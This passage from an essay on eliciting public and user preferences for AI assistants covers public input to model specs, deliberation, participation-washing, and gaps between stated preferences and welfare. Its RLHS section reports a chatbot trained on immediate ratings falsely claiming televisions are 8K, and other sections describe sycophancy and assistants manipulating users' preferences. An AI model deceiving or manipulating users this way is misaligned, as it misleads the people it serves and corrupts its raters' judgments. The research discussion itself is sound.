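OpenAI said the adopted changes would appear in the next release of its Model Spec, but changing the Spec does not immediately change what ChatGPT does. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a target, usually up to three months ahead of the models, and says training can lag behind it. The evidence that public input changed a model's behaviour is therefore weaker here than for Collective Constitutional AI, where the researchers trained two models and compared them.

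OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt public proposals that affect rules with more authority in the Spec. Some rules are fixed, while others are defaults that users can override, and tone is among the easiest defaults for users to change. OpenAI could therefore act more readily on a survey finding that people wanted a less warm assistant than on a request to relax a safety rule.

The company had been working towards public input for some time. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people. In January 2026, Hitzig and colleagues published a further round based on the criteria that participants had scored or written for themselves. They turned these into a scoring system for new answers. An answer's score is the sum, over every criterion it meets, of

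average rating × (number of raters)^¼

divided by the highest total that any answer could reach. A criterion with 16 raters counts twice as much as an equally popular one with a single rater. The fourth root keeps heavily rated criteria from swamping the rest.

They then tested the scores on 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, who ranked fresh answers to 140 of the prompts. When two answers had different scores, an individual preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores predicted the group's average ranking better, putting about 75% of pairs in the right order, because individual tastes partly cancel out in an average. For the warm assistant, criteria like these could help a developer choose a default but would be a poor guide to what any one user wants.

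The criteria can also conflict with what a particular user wants. One prompt came from a parent who wanted help talking to their child about "our beliefs on being gay". Under the final criteria, the model should keep a neutral tone but also affirm that same-sex relationships are as legitimate as heterosexual ones. A parent with traditional religious beliefs might object to that. Supporters of the criterion may reply that a general-purpose assistant also has to consider the child's interests. The participants were proposing a standard for other people's conversations, so their scores are weak evidence of what this parent wanted.

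Hitzig and colleagues present the scores as a tool for diagnosing how models behave and do not report any change to the Model Spec. They tested whether the scores predicted how people ranked answers, so this round did not measure users' welfare either.

### What discussion adds

Neither project included discussion among participants: Polis voters could read each other's statements but not argue about them, and OpenAI's participants ranked answers separately. In a deliberative forum, organisers poll a group, give them briefing material, have them discuss the subject and poll them again. Citizens' assemblies and citizens' juries are similar, but often take longer and end with recommendations.

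The briefing, the discussion and the second poll could each improve a decision about the warm assistant. The briefing could explain what trials have found about loneliness and dependence. In the discussion, someone who wants the assistant for spreadsheets might hear from a widower who talks to it every evening, or from a teacher worried about her pupils. The second poll shows whether people changed their minds, and its results should be closer to an informed preference than their first reactions were.

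Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a forum on generative AI in 2023 with about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants answered questions before and after discussing them in small online groups. By the end, most accepted that chatbots could behave like humans as long as users were informed. A developer can act on that condition, which a yes-or-no question about human-like chatbots would have missed. But accepting a human-like chatbot in principle is not evidence of how anyone would fare after months of using one.

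A change between the two polls also needs careful interpretation. If support for a warm default falls from 65% to 50%, the discussion may have given people good reasons to be cautious, the briefing may have dwelt on the risks, or news coverage that week may have swayed them. Organisers can rule out the news by polling a similar group twice without discussion in between. They can check the briefing by having people on opposing sides approve it beforehand, or by giving different groups different versions.

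Deliberation has a more basic limit when the product is new. If no participant has used a warm assistant for six months, they can only predict what it would be like. A forum held after a trial could also draw on participants' experience.

Huang and colleagues suggest that discussion might have made the public's constitution more reflective, and OpenAI says it would want more deliberation and expert input before making more consequential changes. Both would need more of participants' time. Voting on 38 statements takes a few minutes, while a forum takes hours or days, which not everyone can spare. Participants also become better informed than the people who will use the product, so a default they choose may be wise but still annoy customers who have never heard the arguments for it.

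### Consultation without power

Some researchers doubt that exercises like these give the public any real say. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) summarizes the criticism, associated with Sloane and colleagues, Birhane and colleagues, and others, that participation can become unpaid or underpaid work, or a show of consultation, in which people supply data and lend legitimacy to a project without influencing its decisions. This is usually called "participation-washing". The criticism builds on Sherry Arnstein's older "ladder" of citizen participation, which separates token consultation from arrangements that give citizens power.

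The criticism applies to both projects, though not equally. In Collective Constitutional AI, the researchers used a fixed formula to pick the statements, so they could not simply drop a popular principle they disliked. But they decided what counted as relevant, how many ideas to include and how to word them. Participants had no say over whether to build or release the model, and Huang and colleagues warn that work like theirs could distract from the need for public input into such decisions.

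OpenAI's participants had less control. The company selected the prompts, interpreted the answers and decided which proposals to accept. OpenAI says that anyone at the company can suggest changes to the Model Spec, but a group of staff from across the company gives final approval. That group also has the company's interests to consider, since the version of the Spec dated 27 October 2025 lists protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm among its goals, alongside serving users and preventing serious harm (OpenAI, 2025). A member of the public whose proposal is rejected cannot easily tell which of these goals was the reason.

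Mushkani mapped participation in 131 projects from 36 countries, mostly in public services, civic groups and humanitarian work. He recorded the stages at which people took part, counting a project more than once if it involved them at several stages.

| Stage | Projects |
| --- | --- |
| Defining the problem | 85 |
| Governance | 72 |
| Evaluation | 57 |
| Data collection | 37 |
| Deployment | 33 |
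| Design | 24 |
| Model training | 16 |
| Model development | 9 |

Collective Constitutional AI is unusual in using public input to train a model. But people may have more power earlier, when a problem is being defined. Residents who take part at that stage may be able to say that the problem doesn't need AI at all, which is a bigger decision than any the Polis voters could make.

The map cannot show how common participation-washing is, because Mushkani included a project only if public documents described a way for people to influence its decisions. That rule excluded the emptiest exercises, which probably helps explain why he classed only 6 of the 131 projects as public consultation and 39 as led by communities. He also searched mainly in English and German, and half the projects were in North America or Europe. He recorded who took part, how and at what stage, but had no field for how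 the people affected fared afterwards.

One defence of public input is that it is fair. Huang and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that developers should look for principles people widely regard as fair, because people are unlikely to agree on a single true morality. People may accept a result they dislike if the process gave nobody an arbitrary advantage. Fairness is a better defence of the Polis vote, where everyone could propose and vote on the same terms, than of a survey whose sponsor makes the final decision.

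Another reply is that a developer remains responsible for what it releases, so it has to be able to refuse what the public asks for. If a majority voted for something that would harm a minority or a group of children, few critics would want the company to go along with it. On this view, OpenAI's refusal to allow more tailored political content doesn't prove that its consultation was a sham. The reply is harder to accept when a company decides only afterwards which answers count. A company could partly answer the criticism, and still keep its veto, by saying in advance which decisions are open and what evidence would justify overruling the result.

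Openness also helps outsiders judge how much influence people had. Mushkani proposes that every project should at least document who took part, at what stage, which decisions they could influence and how their input was used in those decisions. Huang and colleagues published the votes and code they used to create the constitution, so anyone can rerun the selection with a different cut-off. OpenAI released its survey data and gave reasons for rejecting proposals. Outsiders can compare what people asked for with what changed in the Spec, but they have to rely on the company's account of how it decided on those changes.

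## Why answers given in advance can differ from later welfare

A developer could run a flawless survey, follow its results and still release an assistant that leaves the respondents worse off. Economists, computer scientists and philosophers have described several ways this can happen. People may know too little about the product when they answer. The assistant may mislead them about the consequences of its advice. They may use it on impulse, more than they think they should. Months of use may also change what they want, and the developer then has to decide whether to follow the earlier or the later answer.

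### Unfamiliar products

Camara, Immorlica and Lucier (2025), in *Eliciting Informed Preferences*, start from the effort it takes people to learn their own preferences. Their running example is OpenAI trying to forecast demand for GPT-5 before its launch. Consumers don't yet know what the product would be worth to them, and testing it properly might take a week. Few people will spend a week preparing for a survey, so they answer from what they already know.

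Economists often use the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak (BDM) mechanism to measure how much people would pay for a product. Each participant names the most they would pay, and the researcher then draws a price at random. Anyone who named at least that much buys the product at the drawn price. The amount people name affects whether they buy but not the price, so they have no reason to lie. But someone who knows little about the product can only guess what it is worth to them.

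Honest guesses can be worse than no survey at all, as Camara and colleagues prove with an example that fits the warm assistant well. Suppose the assistant is worth £10 a month to half the population and nothing to the other half. Everyone watches a free demonstration. There is an even chance that the company has staged it so well that everybody likes it. Otherwise it is faithful, and only the people who would benefit like it. Viewers cannot tell which kind they saw. For someone who liked it, the chance of benefiting is

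P(benefits | liked it) = 0.5 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2/3

These viewers offer £6.67 and the rest offer nothing, so the average offer is £6.67 if the demonstration was staged and £3.33 if it was faithful. The true average is £5 in both cases. A developer who knew the odds could have worked this out without asking anyone. A larger sample would not help, because everyone saw the same demonstration and their errors are in the same direction.

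Camara and colleagues propose adding a stage of betting. Before naming their own price, participants predict the average price that the others will name, and they earn a bonus for accuracy. Each participant receives

λ × score(prediction, others' average) − price paid, if they buy

The score comes from a "proper scoring rule", a formula under which people expect to earn most by reporting their real beliefs, and λ sets the size of the bonus. A large bonus makes it worthwhile to learn anything that improves the prediction. Someone who liked the demonstration, then tested the assistant for a week and found it useless, would realise that the demonstration was staged and that other people had probably named high prices. The bonus therefore gives her a reason to find out what the assistant is worth to her, even though it pays her for predicting other people.

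If everyone tested for a week, the average would be £5 either way, and testing would no longer help anyone predict it. So people have a reason to test only while others share the same errors. Camara and colleagues show that betting can push participants to learn until their remaining errors are almost uncorrelated and cancel out in the average.

Their guarantee has two parts, and both apply as the sample and the bonuses grow. First, there is at least one equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies where nobody can gain by changing only their own, in which the estimate matches the average value that fully informed people would report. Second, in every equilibrium, the estimate is at least as good as the best guess a developer could make from the participants' shared starting beliefs. Everyone may still report the same uninformed guess, because if nobody expects the others to learn anything, there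 may be nothing to gain from learning.

The guarantee covers only the average. Camara and colleagues prove that no mechanism can provide even the weaker part of it for the share of people who would pay a given price, or for the revenue-maximizing price. This seriously limits its use for choosing a default, because an average price can hide disagreement, as can the average weight in a choice experiment.

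The mechanism also relies on unlimited bonuses, very large samples and participants who share the same starting beliefs, and its inventors leave testing it on real people to future work. They assume that people can learn what a product is worth to them with enough effort. In a week, the man who lives alone might learn how well the assistant drafts his emails, but he can't find out whether he will be lonelier in six months.

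Some information about how a product affects people's welfare may become available only after they have it. *Data-Driven Mechanism Design* (Bergemann, Bojko and colleagues, 2025) studies a setting in which participants' reports alone cannot produce an efficient allocation, even under favourable conditions. The paper's solution also uses data that becomes available after the allocation.

### Foresight and hindsight

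Raters who judge advice as soon as they receive it have to guess how it will turn out, and the adviser can influence the guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, distinguish two ways of valuing a conversation:

foresight value = Σ b(s) × U(s)

hindsight value = Σ P(s) × U(s)

Here s is a possible state of the world, such as a television having the right resolution, and U(s) is how well the user fares in that state, given what they go on to do. b(s) is the probability the user assigns to s after the conversation, and P(s) is the probability assigned by a model of the world that is not given the conversation. What a chatbot tells the user can therefore change b but not P. As a result, training on immediate ratings rewards a chatbot for raising people's hopes as well as for helping them.

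Liang and colleagues score shopping advice 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the purchase fails the customer's requirement. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid, so paying £800 when £600 would have done scores 0.75.

Suppose a customer needs an 8K television. The listing for the cheapest set does not give its resolution, and there is a 10% chance that it is 8K. A reassuring chatbot convinces the customer that the chance is 90%.

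| Chatbot's answer | Customer's decision | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "This one should be perfect for you" | Buys it | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8 |
| "The listing doesn't give the resolution" | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |

The reassuring answer scores 0.8 higher than the alternative if the customer rates it immediately, but 0.8 lower if the customer rates it after the television arrives.

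To test whether training produces this behaviour, Liang and colleagues trained small open models to advise on shopping, restaurants and courses of study. A larger model simulated the customers, predicted what would happen to them and chose the better of two conversations. These choices supplied 10,000 training comparisons for each task. In ordinary training the larger model chose straight after the conversations, while in hindsight training it was first given a simulated outcome, such as whether the purchase met the customer's needs.

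On the shopping task, ordinary training steadily raised the simulated customers' satisfaction while their actual results fell below zero. One model trained this way claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. Hindsight training raised both satisfaction and results. The benefit carried over to other tasks. Hindsight training on shopping alone raised one model's average score on tests of whether it invents facts from 0.44 to 0.50, while the score after ordinary training was 0.43.

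They then ran a study with 200 people, recruited online and assigned at random to one of the two chatbots. Each participant received a shopping requirement, asked the chatbot about products whose features were hidden, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the item or return it.

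| Measure | Ordinary training | Hindsight training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual result (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same for a chatbot that helped people and one that mostly misled them, so a developer who had only those ratings couldn't have detected that they were unreliable. The ratings tracked results among people using the hindsight-trained chatbot but had no significant relationship with results among people using the other one, so the unreliability came from the training.

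The participants spent no money of their own and learned the outcome within minutes, so the study is evidence about the effect of knowing the consequences, but provides little evidence about the effect of time passing. A television's resolution is also a plain fact, whereas predicting the warm assistant's effects would require simulating half a year of a lonely person's social life. Liang and colleagues argue that a chatbot has no incentive to exploit errors in the simulation, because what it tells the user doesn't affect the simulated prediction. That removes one danger, but a simulation that exaggerated the comfort people take from chatting would still consistently favour warmer answers. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulations.

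### Impulse and considered preference

People sometimes overuse a product even when they know what it will do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) illustrates this with a bowl of potato chips at a party. A host who sees the bowl empty may conclude that the guests want more, when some of them hope it will be taken away. A company that offers more of whatever keeps people on its app can make the same mistake, even if it cares only about their happiness.

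Their model splits each user into two decision-makers. "System 2" is thoughtful and plans ahead, while "system 1" is impulsive and reacts to whatever it has just seen. Kleinberg and colleagues had posts and videos in mind, but for the warm assistant we can think of a series of exchanges. If an exchange appeals to system 1, the user carries on without thinking. If it does not, system 2 decides whether to stay. Four quantities determine how the session goes:

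- v is the average value of an exchange to system 2, for as long as it still wants something from the session.
- W is the value of whatever the user would otherwise be doing.
- q is the probability, after each exchange, that system 2 still wants more.
- p is the probability that an exchange appeals to system 1. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

On average, system 2 benefits from 1/(1 − q) exchanges. The user then stays for another p/(1 − p) exchanges out of impulse, gaining nothing and giving up W each time. The expected net benefit S and session length T are

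S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

A user who can see that S would be negative stays away, which makes both figures zero. With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the results are:

| Moreishness (p) | Exchanges per session | Net benefit to the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 (five-sixths) | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (14 if she came) | 0 (−4 if she came) |

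A developer who wanted the longest sessions would set moreishness at five-sixths, where the user gets no benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximizing session length always leaves the user with no benefit when moreishness is the only thing the developer can change. The developer would see use climb steadily until one more small increase in moreishness made the user quit.

Longer sessions can also be a good sign. If the developer left p at 0 and made the assistant useful for longer by raising q from 0.8 to 0.9, sessions would again last ten exchanges, but the user's net benefit would be 10. The developer could not tell this assistant from the one that does the user no good by session length alone. Session length can mislead even when the user feels no impulse to continue, for instance when an assistant takes ten messages to explain what it could have explained in two. Kleinberg and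 colleagues find that maximising use comes close to maximising welfare when none of the content is very moreish and all of it has similar value.

In this model, asking people what they want can correct conclusions drawn from their behaviour. Kleinberg and colleagues propose asking users how much time they want to spend and comparing their answers with the time they actually spend. A user who wants five exchanges but has ten is probably using something that is hard to stop using. Users can also rate sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length at first and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and hard to stop using. A developer should not aim only to eliminate unwanted use, because the easiest way to do that is to drive people away.

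Newcomers are in a worse position because the model assumes that users can estimate the overall benefit of a session, including the part they spend on impulse. Someone who has never used a warm assistant may plan for five exchanges and not anticipate the urge to continue. If p is 0.9, she expects a benefit of 5 but suffers a loss of 4. She would sincerely tell a survey that she wanted the product, and her long early sessions would seem to confirm it. Her stated and revealed preferences would agree, even though the product made her worse off.

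A user who does understand the pull might try to retrain the system by using it less. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) considers someone who wants calm music while working, on a service that profits when autoplay runs longer. If she listens no matter what it plays, the service has no incentive to choose calm music. She can steer its recommendations toward calm music only by giving up some sessions.

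Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the user's real ones, which is a judgment about welfare rather than a finding. Someone who planned to talk for ten minutes and stayed for an hour may have needed the company more than they were willing to admit. In a version of the model where more moreish content is also more valuable, some appeal to impulse can leave the user better off than none.

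### Preferences that the product changes

The discussion so far has assumed that the user has one settled view of what is good for her, which ignorance or impulse can keep her from following. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In one of its examples, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, then later tells it to order her some. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn to soothe her worries about health because that works better than encouraging her to eat well. She would end up truly satisfied, although her earlier self would have been horrified.

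Their model gives a person a different reward function for each state of mind θ. The function R_θ scores an assistant's action from the point of view of someone in that state, and the action can move the person into another state. Over a series of steps, the total is

U = Σ R_θ(action at step t)

The total depends on which θ does the scoring at each step. Take Bob, whose assistant can either show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them to him turns him into a believer. Before that, he scores each showing at −100, and as a believer he scores it at +100. Suppose that leaving him alone scores 0. Three showings in a row then come out as follows:

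| Whose view counts | Scores | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bob at the start ("initial reward") | −100, −100, −100 | −300 |
| Bob at each moment ("real-time reward") | −100, +100, +100 | +100 |
| Bob at the end ("final reward") | +100, +100, +100 | +300 |

Only the first method would have the assistant leave Bob alone. Carroll and colleagues argue that systems recommending videos or posts come closest to maximising real-time reward, since they count each click as it happens. Standard training on human ratings resembles maximising final reward, because people rate an answer after it may have influenced them. On this view, we should expect sycophancy, since flattery is one way to change the person doing the rating.

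Carroll and colleagues give reasons to doubt that it is safest to record what people want at the start and stick to it. If the developer asks a user, Bob, when he already holds a belief, the assistant will act to keep him believing it and pull him back if he starts to doubt. They call this "lock-in". Asking again from time to time may not help, because Bob will still hold the belief and give the same answer. Recording early wishes can also block improvement. If a man who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought helps train his own therapy chatbot, it may keep encouraging them past the point when he would otherwise have begun to question them.

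The last case, adapted from Derek Parfit, concerns a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. His assistant can motivate him to become one, but he will then hate being a poet and score his new life at −10 for every step. An assistant that followed his first answer would make him a poet and keep him one indefinitely.

Shortening the period over which the assistant maximises reward does not reliably help. A system that maximises only the reward from its next step cannot plan to persuade users gradually, but it will still serve clickbait because it doesn't account for the trust it will lose.

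Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either permits influence people might object to or is too cautious to be useful. The most cautious of their own proposals allows an assistant to act only if every version of the person would prefer the result to having no assistant. Under this rule, the assistant would have to leave Bob alone. The rule would also exclude any design for the warm assistant that pleases regular users but would have dismayed them before they started using it.

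We can't tell from the scores whether a person's earlier or later view should count. A child who hates practising for music lessons but grows to love it could have exactly the same scores as Bob with his conspiracy theories. Most people would side with the child's later view but with Bob's earlier one. Explaining why requires describing how each of them changed, which the scores don't measure.

These toy examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would, and they treat people's preferences as known. Measuring how much real assistants shift people's preferences requires trials that follow users for weeks.

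### Experiences that people cannot imagine

The philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that some experiences change people so much that they cannot evaluate them beforehand. Under expected utility theory, a rational person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. Paul told The Good Men Project that this works well for choosing an ice cream, because people can judge what each flavour would be worth to them. They cannot do this calculation for a dramatically new experience because they do not know how much they would value the outcome.

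Paul's best-known examples include having a child. The John Templeton Foundation's *pregnant pause* describes how another philosopher, Fiona Woollard, became pregnant and struggled to explain her new understanding to people who had never been pregnant. Such experiences teach people something they could not have learned any other way. They may also change what people care about most, so that even a perfect description of life afterwards would leave them unsure whether to judge it by their present values or their future ones.

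Asking people who have already made a choice may not settle whether it is a good one. Paul (2019), in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, imagines being offered one chance to become a vampire. All the vampires she consults tell her to do it. They know what the life is like, but they are judging it as vampires. A developer who surveys only contented long-term users of a warm assistant faces a milder form of the same problem.

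Trying a chatbot for ten minutes is more like trying ice cream than becoming a vampire or a parent, since the user can stop and little has changed. Paul's argument becomes more relevant if the change is gradual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* makes this point about love, which can transform someone even though the first coffee and the dinner that follows do not. If an assistant gradually became someone's main confidant, there might be no single moment when they could have decided whether to let that happen.

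### Whether the earlier answer has special standing

A survey before release collects people's views before the product has had any chance to change them. Some would say that this gives those views a special authority. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Using an AI product can change what a person wants from it.
2. The developer chooses the features that cause the change, and may profit from it.
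3. If a product would have won someone's approval whether or not it was good for them, their approval is weak evidence that it is good for them.
4. The product has not shaped an answer that the person gave before using it.
5. So when the two answers conflict, the earlier one deserves extra weight.

The first step is a claim about what happens to users, which trials can test. Few would dispute the second, because a company that charges monthly gains when its customers grow attached.

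Step 3 explains why we discount what Bob says once he believes, but it doesn't justify discounting every preference that a product has helped to form. As Carroll and colleagues point out, changing people is the main purpose of a tutor or a therapy chatbot. It would be unfair to tell an adult who now loves the piano that her enjoyment doesn't count because the lessons produced it. We should ask instead whether she would have approved regardless. If users say they like a warm assistant because they sleep better and argue less with their families, a researcher can check whether they do. But if they can say only that they would miss it, we would expect the same approval whether the companion was good for them or merely habit-forming.

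Step 4 is true only in a narrow sense, because earlier AI products may have influenced respondents even if the new one has not. People come to a survey with impressions from advertising, films and other chatbots, and by the time of the British survey a third of adults were already using AI for company or emotional support. If earlier products had already given people a taste for constant reassurance, the survey would record that taste as though it were independent of them, and designing the new product to satisfy it would produce lock-in.

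The conclusion also holds only if other things are equal, and the main objection is that they are not. An answer given before use is independent because the person has not lived with the assistant, but it is poorly informed for the same reason. Someone who has used the assistant for six months knows whether its jokes become tiresome and whether its questions about her day are comforting or annoying. Her earlier answer was given without that knowledge.

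People can learn about a product's likely effects before months of use have influenced them. A developer could tell them what happened to similar people in a trial, or show them a simulated outcome before asking, as Liang and colleagues did with their judges. If Paul is right, they would still not know what it is like to depend on the product. But they would know more than someone looking at a product description, and they would have less reason than a devoted user to defend the product.

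The two answers may also deserve trust on different subjects. The later one is better evidence about tone, memory and how often the assistant should ask questions, because people learn what they want in these areas by using it. The earlier one deserves more trust on how large a part the assistant should play in someone's life, because that is the preference heavy use is most likely to change.

How much weight each answer deserves also depends on the theory of welfare. A hedonist counts all of a contented user's pleasure, whatever caused it. A desire theorist has to decide whether the poet's ambition or his later misery is better evidence of what he wants from his life as a whole. On an objective list theory, neither the advance answer nor the later one is enough to establish how well the user is doing.

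Developers could learn more from the earlier answers by also asking people how they would feel about their preferences changing. For example, they could ask, "Would you mind if, six months from now, you preferred talking to the assistant to phoning a friend?" Carroll and colleagues note that their model has no explicit way to represent preferences about how one's own preferences should change, and that including them might help to show which influences are legitimate. If a person says she would mind, the developer can check later whether the change has happened, even if she no longer minds by then. She might say at that point that she had misjudged what the friendship was worth or how much the assistant would help. How much weight to give her earlier and later views is a policy question, but the developer would at least know that she had considered the possibility in advance and had not wanted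 it.

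## Experiments comparing what people say with what they choose and how they fare

Researchers can test how far to trust people's answers by checking later what the same people did or how they felt. Economists have done this for decades with prices, and psychologists with emotions. Similar experiments now exist for AI, but most compare people's answers with a choice or with performance on a task, and few measure anything close to welfare.

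### What people say they would pay

Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would pay or do and what they pay or do when the choice is real. To measure it, researchers need two prices for the same product. The hypothetical price comes from a survey question or a choice experiment in which nobody pays. To get the real one, researchers hold an auction or use the BDM mechanism, so that anyone who names a high enough price has to buy. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, divide one average by the other:

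bias ratio = average hypothetical price / average real price

Across 115 comparisons from 77 studies, people overstated what they would pay by 21% on average. In 16 of the comparisons, they understated it.

Other reviews report larger figures. *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) found a median ratio of 1.35 across 28 studies. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* reports overstatement by a factor of two across 87 studies, and *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* reports a factor of 3.2 across 50 papers.

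Part of this range comes from how the reviews calculate an average. Murphy and colleagues found that a few studies had very high ratios, which raise a mean but barely affect a median. For example, five studies with ratios of 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 10 have a median of 1.3 and a mean of 3. Schmidt and Bijmolt averaged the logarithms of the ratios, which would give 1.9 in this example, and left out two extreme results. The reviews also differ in the goods they cover. Schmidt and Bijmolt looked only at private goods and services, while earlier reviews concentrated on public goods.

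Their figures are therefore the most useful for a paid assistant, but the bias varied with the product and the method. For everyday goods, their model predicts that people overstate what they would pay by 9% when researchers ask for a price directly and by 19% when researchers infer it from a choice experiment. For specialty goods, which people put a lot of effort into choosing, the figures are 28% and 40%. If a choice experiment suggested that people would pay £14 a month for a warm assistant, and the assistant counted as a specialty good, a better estimate would be £10.

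Many researchers had expected choice experiments to do better than direct questions because making choices in an experiment resembles shopping. Schmidt and Bijmolt suggest that respondents may make their first choice almost arbitrarily and then stay consistent with it, which would make their answers look like a firm preference.

They found no sign that the bias was larger for innovations, or that letting people test a product first made it smaller. This doesn't contradict the argument that people know too little about unfamiliar products, because the ratio doesn't measure that ignorance. Someone who wrongly believes that an assistant will cure his loneliness will offer too much in both the survey and the auction, and the two errors will largely cancel out. People can mean what they said, giving a ratio of 1, and still be wrong about what the product would do for them.

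A common remedy for hypothetical bias is "cheap talk", a short script that warns respondents about the bias before they answer. Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga (2025) examined twelve articles that had tested such scripts and published the wording, in *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments*. Three found that the warning worked, and four reported mixed results. Earlier research suggests that it works best when people know little about the product, which is encouraging for surveys before a release.

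Measuring what people will actually pay requires a version of the product that they can buy. A developer who is still deciding what to build will usually have to use a correction from studies of other products. Users of a free assistant mostly give up time, not money, and none of these ratios measure time.

### What people expect to feel

The best-known finding from research on affective forecasting is that people overestimate how much events will affect their happiness. In *Immune Neglect* (1998), Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after getting or being denied tenure. The professors expected the decision to make a large difference, but among people who had already been through it, those denied tenure were about as happy as those who got it.

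The forecasts and the outcomes in that study came from different people. Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert (2003), in *Location, Location, Location*, avoided this problem by following students whose university assigned them to halls of residence by lottery. The students expected their happiness to depend heavily on which hall they got, but a year later the hall had made little difference. They had focused on features that differed between halls, such as the buildings and location, and paid too little attention to features that would be similar anywhere, such as roommates' company. A survey that describes two assistants differing only in warmth could lead respondents to make the same mistake.

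Levine, Lench and colleagues questioned the size of this error in *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012). They pointed out that many researchers had asked people to predict how they would feel about an event but later asked them how they felt in general. A voter can be miserable about an election and cheerful overall because he isn't thinking about it. When the two questions matched, people predicted the strength of their feelings much better. Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The Impact Bias Is Alive and Well* (2013) that this analysis had left out many studies with contrary results. The dispute was mainly about how strongly people feel at first. Levine and colleagues accepted that people may overestimate how long a feeling will last, and duration matters more to a developer interested in the effects of months of use.

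Forecasts that are too extreme can still be informative. In a 2012 meta-analysis, Mathieu and Gosling found that the people who expected to feel best tended to feel best, although the relationship was modest. A developer might therefore learn something about who would enjoy a warm assistant, even if everyone overestimated how much they would enjoy it.

Other people's experience can improve a forecast. Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues (2009), in *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice*, asked women to predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Their predictions were more accurate when they knew how another woman had rated the same man than when they had seen his photograph and profile, though most believed the profile would help more. Showing prospective users the ratings of people who had tried an assistant might also improve their predictions. However, the dates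 lasted only five minutes, and pilot users' ratings would be useful only for the period those users had experienced.

Affective forecasting studies measure feelings, so on a hedonist view they compare people's answers with part of their welfare. Despite the errors these studies find, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) found in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* that people's choices do take substantial account of what they think will make them happier. They gave 2,699 people hypothetical decisions and asked which option they would choose, which would make them happier, or both. One decision was between a job paying $80,000 a year with time for 7.5 hours of sleep a night and a job paying $140,000 with time for only six.

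On average, the two answers matched 83% of the time, though the figure ranged from well below 50% to above 95% depending on the decision and how the question was worded. Some agreement would occur by chance. If 80% of people chose the first job and 80% expected it to make them happier, the answers would match 68% of the time even if they were unrelated. Still, expected happiness was by far the best single predictor of choice among the things the researchers measured. Respondents might have tried to look consistent, but the main findings held up in versions that placed the two questions far apart or put them to different people.

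When people chose an option they didn't expect to make them happier, they often had reasons, since they also gave weight to a sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status. They were more likely to choose the better-paid option than to expect it to make them happier. Choices and expected happiness matched least in scenarios built to resemble decisions that students considered important in their own lives. Someone who takes a less happy path for the sake of her family has made a mistake only if her own happiness is all that matters. Many objective list theories would also count her family, as would a desire theory if she wants her family to do well.

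Benjamin and colleagues showed that people's stated choices mostly follow their own beliefs about what would be good for them. But people were predicting both what they would choose and what would be good for them, so the study could not show that they would have been happier with what they chose. Together with the forecasting research, this suggests that survey respondents can sincerely try to identify what is best for them and still be wrong about how it will feel.

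Real choices are not always a better guide than stated preferences. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) notes that someone who considers life priceless may still forget to fasten a seatbelt. Economists who infer the value of a longer life from the wages of dangerous jobs rely on the choices of unusual workers, who must judge tiny differences in the risk of death. Abdel Haq and colleagues instead asked a broadly representative sample of Americans to choose between pairs of invented life stories, and gave the same pairs to GPT-5.4. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's did, and the researchers estimate that it picked the majority's favourite in 86 to 92% of pairs. The earlier objection to simulating people's reactions to a new product still applies, because these choices were hypothetical and concerned familiar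 things such as work and family, so the result does not show that a developer could ask the model instead of surveying users.

### Why people want help with writing

Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, studied when an email program should offer to draft a reply. They created 16 scenarios for a project manager at a technology company, varying the email's urgency, the effort needed to reply, the sender's importance and whether the request was routine. Fifty people who handled email at work each saw 15 pairs of scenarios and chose which email they would rather have AI help with. Afterwards, they ranked the four factors by importance.

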